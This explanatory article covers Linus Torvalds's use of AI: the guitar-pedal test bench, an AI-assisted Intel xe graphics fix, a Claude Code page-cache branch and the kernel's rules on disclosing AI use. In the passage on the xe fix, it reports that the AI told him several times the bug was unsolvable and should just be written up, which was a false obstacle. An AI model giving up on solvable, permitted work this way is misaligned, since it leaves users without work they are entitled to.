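Six of the nine commits in the merge are about testing. They extend a test bench that Torvalds added on 10 August. He wrote in *Validation* that the effects had "never been measured" before then. For an earlier test of the tuner, he recorded himself plucking strings and planned a Python visualizer to compare the pedal's calculations with standard ones. His messages about the bench and the tuner test don't mention AI.

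The bench compiles the pedal's own audio code to run on a regular computer. It replaces only the parts that touch the hardware, a timer and the pointers to incoming and outgoing sound, with ordinary memory. Torvalds chose this over a separate imitation of the pedal because an imitation would be only "a second opinion" about what the code does.

The standard test signal is a 440 Hz tone. At 48,000 samples a second, 12,000 samples hold exactly 110 cycles of it, so each harmonic can be measured cleanly. The tone also exposes aliasing, an error in which a harmonic above half the sample rate appears at a wrong, lower frequency. The 55th harmonic of 440 Hz is 24,200 Hz, which appears at 23,800 Hz. That isn't a multiple of 440, so it stands out from the true harmonics. With a 480 Hz tone, the 51st harmonic would appear at 23,520 Hz, the same frequency as the 49th, which would hide the error.

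Torvalds then checked the bench against a real pedal. He ran a test tone through the boost effect on both. Every harmonic agreed to 0.00 dB, and the aliasing agreed to 0.04 dB. He also ran a cable from the pedal's output back to its input to measure the converters. They added 1.08 ms of delay, and their gain stayed constant to 0.001 dB.

The September commits add a null test with recorded sound. The program runs the same recording through the pedal and the bench, then subtracts one result from the other, which leaves silence if the two match. At first the pedal mixed the recording with input from the guitar jack, so noise from the jack limited how close to silence the result could get. Four days after the merge, in *Add a USB input mode that replaces the jack*, Torvalds (2026) added a setting that ignores the jack.

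These tests can find a setting with no effect, a filter at the wrong frequency, unwanted aliasing or code that behaves differently on the pedal's processor. They would catch many of the mistakes an AI might make in the C code. But if Opus gave a cone twice the correct mass, the bench and the pedal would both use the wrong mass in their simulations, and the null test would come out silent despite the error.

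On 10 September Torvalds reported that when he used his pedal to measure other equipment, its input capacitors caused a consistent error, which at first looked like a fault in the pedal he was testing.

One of the commits in the merge lets a listener compare cabinets by ear at equal loudness. This is sensible because people tend to prefer the louder of two sounds. It makes Torvalds's preference more trustworthy, though that preference still only shows which simulation he likes.

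Checking whether a simulated cabinet is realistic would require comparing it with a real one. Yeh's slides describe how researchers measured a 12-inch cabinet with a Celestion Vintage 30, the same speaker the old simulator gives as its example. They measured its sound in an echo-free room, the cone's vibration with a laser, and the voltage and current. Torvalds reports no such measurements for his five cabinets. A blind test with experienced guitarists would be a cheaper alternative.

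### Compared with January

In January, Torvalds credited the AI only with a viewing tool. By September, an AI model had supplied numbers that directly affect the sound, and AI had written much of the app players need to turn on the effects.

Torvalds's reasons for using AI had also broadened. In January, it had made up for his weak Python. The cabinet code is in C, which he knows thoroughly, but this time he lacked knowledge of guitar speakers.

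Most of the other effects have no stated connection with AI. Torvalds credits the tape echo to Ricky Sheaves and an imitation of the Klon distortion pedal to Bryan Leavelle, and his descriptions of the reverb, the pitch shifter and the new RAT effect don't mention an AI model. The commit messages therefore aren't enough to estimate the AI's share of the whole project. For AudioNoise, the split between C and Python allowed a rough estimate.

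Torvalds understood the cabinet's design well enough to explain it, and he tested the code against real hardware, so this was not vibe coding in the way the visualizer probably was. But he accepted the speaker parameters the model gave him because the result seemed to work, much as a vibe coder would.

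## Has Torvalds since used AI on Linux itself?

Yes. In August 2026 Torvalds used an AI to track down a bug in one of Linux's graphics drivers, and the fix was due in Linux 7.3, which came out in October. That month he also published an experimental change to the way the kernel reads files, with code written by Anthropic's Claude Code. He had apparently not merged it by early December. In January the press had correctly reported that he kept AI out of his work on Linux, but this remained true for only about seven months.

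His public statements changed faster than the kernel did. By July he was telling developers who objected to AI that they could leave.

### What he said between May and October

Torvalds and Dirk Hohndel held another of their on-stage conversations in Minneapolis in May. Torvalds again compared AI to a compiler, but this time he could also describe its effect on Linux. Brockmeier reported him saying that development had been steady for about 20 years, since the switch to Git, until about half a year earlier. The last two releases had about 20% more commits than the project had seen for years. Torvalds first suspected that companies were rushing to get code into a particular release. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds on How AI is Impacting the Hunt* quotes his later explanation, that AI tools had become "good enough for a lot of people".

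He called the bugs that AI finds "short-term pain", because fixing them improves the code. He had complained about that pain a few days earlier, when announcing a test version of Linux 7.1. According to GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great* (2026), he liked the tools but found that they were making the kernel's security list almost unmanageable. The list is private, so people were using the tools to find and report problems without being able to see that others had already reported them.

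Maintainers were also using AI to review patches. One such tool, Sashiko, comments on patches that developers send to the mailing lists. On 8 June Andrew Morton, who looks after the memory-management code, replied to a patch from Ilya Gladyshev, praising its speed figures and linking to Sashiko's comments. He also raised his own concern about debugging checks that he didn't want to keep long term.

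A dispute over Sashiko broke out in July, according to Ferreira (2026) in *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process*. It was on the mailing list for media drivers, which handle devices such as cameras and TV tuners. TechSpot's *Linus Torvalds tells AI critics to fork Linux or walk away* describes it as a discussion of anti-LLM feelings. A review tool may provoke more resistance than a code generator, because developers who dislike AI can refuse to write code with it but have less say over whether a maintainer runs it on their patches.

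Torvalds replied that he was putting his foot down as the top-level maintainer. In the message, which Willison (2026) reproduces, he wrote that people who had a problem with AI in Linux could "do the open-source thing and fork it", or walk away. He conceded that AI's usefulness might have been less clear a year earlier, but said that anyone who still doubted it "clearly hasn't actually used it". He also wrote that the project should choose its tools based on technical merit, not fear.

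This was a much firmer position than in January, when he had wanted the kernel's documentation to take neither side. It is a reasonable answer to people who think AI reviews are worthless, but it does little to address the concerns of a maintainer who finds them useful but too numerous, or of someone who objects to how companies trained the models. The offer to fork is also less generous than it sounds. The licence allows it, but a fork would have to keep up with thousands of changes in every release.

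Torvalds spoke more about his own habits in Prague on 9 October, again with Hohndel. *Linus Torvalds Says He Likes Using AI* (Rudra, 2026) quotes ZDNet's report of him saying, "I actually really like using AI." He said that he used to think AI was not very good but had changed his mind, that it made programming more enjoyable for him, and that it worked well as long as people treated it as a tool. He recommended vibe coding mainly to newcomers, as a way to "find joy in programming". He also acknowledged that the load on maintainers had become a real problem.

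His example was the guitar pedal. He had written an interface for it in C, wanted something more modern and tried AI for that. "I use AI to do the things that I'm bad at," he said. This fits the AudioNoise visualizer well, but not the kernel work he published a day later, which was in C and in a part of Linux he knows well.

### The August graphics fix

The bug was in xe, the driver for Intel's newer graphics cards. Torvalds had a Battlemage card with 16 GiB of video memory, and his screen stayed black. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Turns to AI to Track Down Intel Xe GPU Bug* (2026) explains that the compositor, which combines windows into one picture, failed on its first request to the card. GDM, which manages the login screen, restarted the compositor, which failed again.

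The card reserves part of its memory for data about compression, and programs must not use that part. The driver calculated the address where the reserved part began, rounded it up to a multiple of 128 KiB and let programs use all the memory below the rounded address.

Suppose the reserved part began at 1,000 KiB. The nearest multiples of 128 are 896 and 1,024. Rounding up to 1,024 lets programs use 24 KiB of reserved memory, so two kinds of data can overwrite each other. Rounding down to 896 leaves 104 KiB unused, which does no harm. The waste is always below 128 KiB, or less than a thousandth of a percent of the memory on Torvalds's card. If the reserved part begins on a multiple of 128 KiB, both methods give the same address, which may be why nobody had noticed the mistake.

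The fix was to replace `round_up()` with `round_down()`. Finding it took 18 boots of the kernel and 24 patches that added more and more debugging code. Memory corruption is hard to trace because the program that fails is often not the one that caused the damage. The AI did much of the repetitive work, adding the debugging code and analysing its output, while Torvalds guided the search.

Willison's *9 posts tagged “linus-torvalds”* reproduces a note in which Torvalds describes the session as "a debug session from hell", enormously helped by the AI. The AI told him "several times" that the problem was unsolvable and that they should just write a report about it, but when he pushed, it went on adding debugging code and analysing the results. He suspected that the people who trained it were less stubborn than he is. He credited the AI by letting it write the commit message, to which he added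 his own note.

It's FOSS's *Linux Creator Linus Torvalds Just Used AI to Fix a Kernel Bug* argues that a vibe coder who didn't understand the code would have accepted the AI's verdict and stopped there. Many probably would have, but a stubborn beginner could also have told the AI to carry on. Torvalds's experience probably mattered more for judging whether each round of debugging was getting closer to the cause.

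It's FOSS also thought that Torvalds would have found the bug without AI, only more slowly, and found no information on which model he used. The article calls the episode rare because he had written a kernel patch himself, not because he had used AI. He also marked the fix for the stable kernels, older releases that receive only corrections, so it has very probably reached users. It is the clearest case of his own AI-assisted work in a released kernel. The AI mostly helped with the search for the bug, since the change was so small.

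### Why readers of one file get in each other's way

The October experiment deals with a problem that kernel developers had been discussing for about two years. When a program reads a file, the kernel keeps a copy of the data in memory, called the page cache, so that the next read doesn't have to wait for the disk. The cache holds the data in folios, blocks of one or more memory pages. Because the kernel sometimes needs that memory for something else, each folio has a reference counter that records how many users it has.

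According to Shutsemau (2025), in *[PATCH] mm/filemap*, the kernel begins a read by finding the folio, adding one to its counter and then checking that the folio still belongs to the file. After copying the data, it subtracts one from the counter.

Updating the counter barely slows a single reader. But before a processor core can change the counter, it must take sole control of the piece of memory that holds it, and the other cores then have to fetch that piece again. If eight threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) read the same spot in a file, each has to change the same counter twice per read, so they end up waiting for each other even though none of them is changing the file.

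Matthew Wilcox, a kernel developer, drew attention to this problem in 2024 because of a customer's workload, according to Rudra. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds posts his first AI-assisted patch to the Linux kernel* says it could affect shared libraries, databases and web servers. Several developers had tried to fix it. Shutsemau's patch, from October 2025, was meant to speed up short reads. Gladyshev's patch, which Morton and Sashiko reviewed in June 2026, kept the counter but reduced the work needed to update it.

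Hugh Dickins, another kernel developer, worried that Shutsemau's approach changed a basic assumption about the page cache. Torvalds replied that the existing code was scarier, because it might add to the counter of a page the kernel had already given to somebody else. In the same message he raised the idea of delaying when the kernel frees cached pages. The October branch relies on this idea, so Claude Code did not have to come up with the basic approach.

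### The Claude Code branch

Torvalds's branch is named `noref-filemap-read-with-llm`, and its main commit dates from 10 October 2026. The branch contains eight patches that let certain reads skip the counter.

Without another safeguard, if a thread skipped the counter, the kernel could give the memory to a different program while the thread was still copying from it, and the thread would read that program's data instead. The patches prevent this with Read-Copy-Update (RCU), a method that Linux already uses in many places. A reader marks the start and end of its work without changing any shared counter. When a folio leaves the cache, the kernel waits for the reads already under way to finish before it reuses the memory, so some memory sits idle for a short time.

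Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Experiments with AI-Generated Kernel Code, Sees 3x Speedup* (2026) gives the results. In the main test, eight threads repeatedly read 16 bytes from the same cached file.

| Threads | Reads per second before | Reads per second after | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 8 million | nearly 9 million | about 1.1 times |
| 4, on separate cores | 9–12 million | 25–26 million | 2.1–2.9 times |
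| 8 | about 10 million | 30–33 million | 3–3.3 times |

Before the change, eight threads together completed only slightly more reads than one thread alone. Each read took about 800 nanoseconds, compared with 125 when only one thread was reading the file. The patches cut the eight-thread time to about 250 nanoseconds. Some slowdown was unavoidable because the eight threads shared four cores.

All the measurements come from Torvalds's laptop, which has an Intel Core i7-8565U processor. He used the ext4 file system and switched off some of the kernel's security protections. These can add a fixed delay to every read, so the gain would probably look smaller with them on. The test also favours the patches because copying 16 bytes takes almost no time, so the counter is a large part of the work. But a server might gain more than a laptop because it has many more cores competing for the same counter.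 The 23-fold improvement in the Tom's Hardware headline doesn't match any of the laptop results and may come from a different test.

Torvalds credited Claude Code with writing the code, the test programs and the first draft of the commit message, all "under my direction". His list of known problems was also based on a review by Claude Code. He wrote that the measurements "were run on my machine", which Linuxiac and Rudra both take to mean he ran them himself.

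This seems to be the first kernel work in which Torvalds credited an AI with writing the code. Tom's Hardware calls it his first AI-assisted kernel patch, but that overlooks the August fix.

The review is harder to trust than the speed test. A mistake in code like this may cause trouble only when one thread reads a folio just as another removes it, so the code can pass ordinary tests for a long time. An AI that reviews its own code may also miss the same mistake twice. Torvalds doesn't say how closely he read the patches, but much of his commit message covers their problems, including possible regressions, compatibility, the way they allocate memory and the overhead of delaying its reuse. Reads that run into missing memory pages also become slower.

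### What has entered the released kernel?

There was no sign by early December 2026 that Torvalds had merged the branch. He had named no target release, and Linuxiac warned on 12 October that the branch was not a finished optimisation. The merge window for Linux 7.4, the two weeks in which Torvalds accepts new work, closed on 1 November. *Linux 7.4's Merge Window is Huge* (Rudra, 2026) lists memory management among the areas that changed but doesn't mention these patches. Torvalds normally takes only fixes after a window closes, so the patches are unlikely to appear before Linux 7.5. The merge window for 7.5 should open in the second half of December if 7.4 keeps to the usual schedule. He could also drop the idea, or leave it to another developer to rewrite.

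AI has affected the released kernel much more through other people's work than through Torvalds's own. Phoronix counted 19,671 commits in the 7.4 merge window, 21% more than the previous record, set by 7.3. Torvalds attributed the growth mainly to AI tools, which had set off a surge of bug fixes and suggested a growing number of patches. He thought a smaller part might come from developers who expected 7.4 to be a long-term support release and wanted their work in it.

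These figures don't show how much of Linux an AI wrote. An AI may find a bug that a person then fixes, and Torvalds noted that the patches AI tools suggest are often rewritten.

A week after the merge window closed, Torvalds (2026) wrote in *Linux 7.4-rc2* that AI had again driven many of the fixes and that he would stop saying so, since "we can just take it for granted". Alexei Starovoitov had told him that fixes were now arriving faster than new reports in BPF, the part of the kernel that checks and runs small programs supplied by users. Torvalds didn't think most other areas had reached that point.

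### What do the rules ask of contributors?

The kernel's rules on AI-written code involve two lines in the commit message. The first is "Signed-off-by", followed by a person's name. Every contributor must add this line, whether or not they used AI, to certify that they have the right to submit the code under the kernel's licence. The documentation forbids AI agents from adding it and makes the person who signs responsible for reviewing the AI's code.

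The second line, "Assisted-by", discloses the use of an advanced coding tool. From January 2026 the documentation asked anyone who used one to add the line, according to *Les responsables de maintenance Linux peuvent soumettre du code généré par l'IA*, an article on the French site Developpez.com.

In October the maintainers agreed to drop the second requirement. They still want to know how a developer made a patch, but no longer think the permanent record needs to include that information, according to LWN, as quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post. They suggested putting it in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. A cover letter stays in the mailing-list archives, but someone who looks up a line of code in Git years later will not see it directly.

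News sites disagreed about whether the change had already happened. On 15 October, Posch's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) reported that it had. A day later, Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) called it a proposal. Probably the maintainers had agreed on it but nobody had yet changed the documentation. Slashdot's headline, *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026), overstates the change, since maintainers still expect an explanation in the cover letter.

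Developers are still responsible for the code they submit. Antipov (2026), in *Linux перестанет спрашивать, писал ли код ИИ*, emphasises that they must understand it and that shoddy code will still not get in.

Torvalds disclosed his use of AI both times, and in October he mentioned it in the branch name. His accounts of who did what are more informative than a one-line tag. But in August he apparently left out the tool's name, which the tag was supposed to record.

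### Objections to the October decision

Brown (2026), in *Zack's Kernel News*, asks whether anyone can identify AI-generated patches if the senders won't say, and whether it matters if the patches are good. Torvalds had already answered much of this in January, when he argued that people who send slop will not label it, and dropping the tag is consistent with that view.

One developer argued on the mailing list for keeping disclosure of AI use. Torvalds replied by comparing AI with compilers, assembler and a text editor, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). According to Slashdot's summary, he also called a ban on AI "utterly stupid", although requiring disclosure is different from banning AI.

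The comparison with a text editor is weaker than it looks, because an AI can write a whole patch for someone who doesn't understand it, as Lorenzo Stoakes had pointed out in January. Reviewers don't need to know which editor someone used, since it doesn't affect whether that person understood the code. Compilers differ from AI in another way. Reviewers read the source code and trust the compiler to translate it correctly, but they have to check the code that an AI writes.

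LPAR's blogger reasonably objects that if the kernel gets worse, nobody will easily be able to tell whether AI-written code was to blame. With a reliable tag, researchers could have compared how often AI-assisted and other commits later needed fixing. That comparison would have depended on people disclosing AI use honestly, but so does the cover letter, which is also harder to search.

The blogger's second objection concerns copyright. The US Copyright Office does not protect AI-generated material, and it expects people who register a mixed work to identify the human-written parts. The blogger concludes that hiding which parts AI wrote will make the kernel's licence, the GPL, unenforceable in the United States, so that companies could make closed versions of Linux, but admits that the courts have not settled the matter. The conclusion seems overstated, because people wrote most of the kernel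 long before these tools existed, and adding AI-written code doesn't cancel the copyright in their work. The tag also recorded only that a tool had helped with a commit, not which lines it wrote.

Some kernel developers had doubts before any of this. Paul McKenney, a senior kernel developer, said in LWN's *Quote of the week* (2025) that he did not yet see a good way to bring AI-written source code into Linux. Ted Ts'o later argued against a ban in LWN's *Quote of the week* (2026). He pointed out that maintainers had used neural networks since as early as 2018 to find bug fixes worth copying into long-term kernels, so banning all code built with AI assistance would mean going back to the kernel in Debian 8, a Linux distribution from 2015. His example is a good argument against defining AI carelessly, but it doesn't address McKenney's concern, because choosing among patches that people wrote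 is different from writing new ones.

Access to the tools may also become a problem. According to LWN's report, as quoted by LPAR, Torvalds ends each AI session with a couple of hours of clean-up, in which the AI checks, for example, whether the comments still match the code. Free access to a model isn't enough for that much work. A company can pay for its developers, but a volunteer who wants to work the way Torvalds does may have to buy a subscription. Torvalds had listed the economics of AI among the open questions in his July message.
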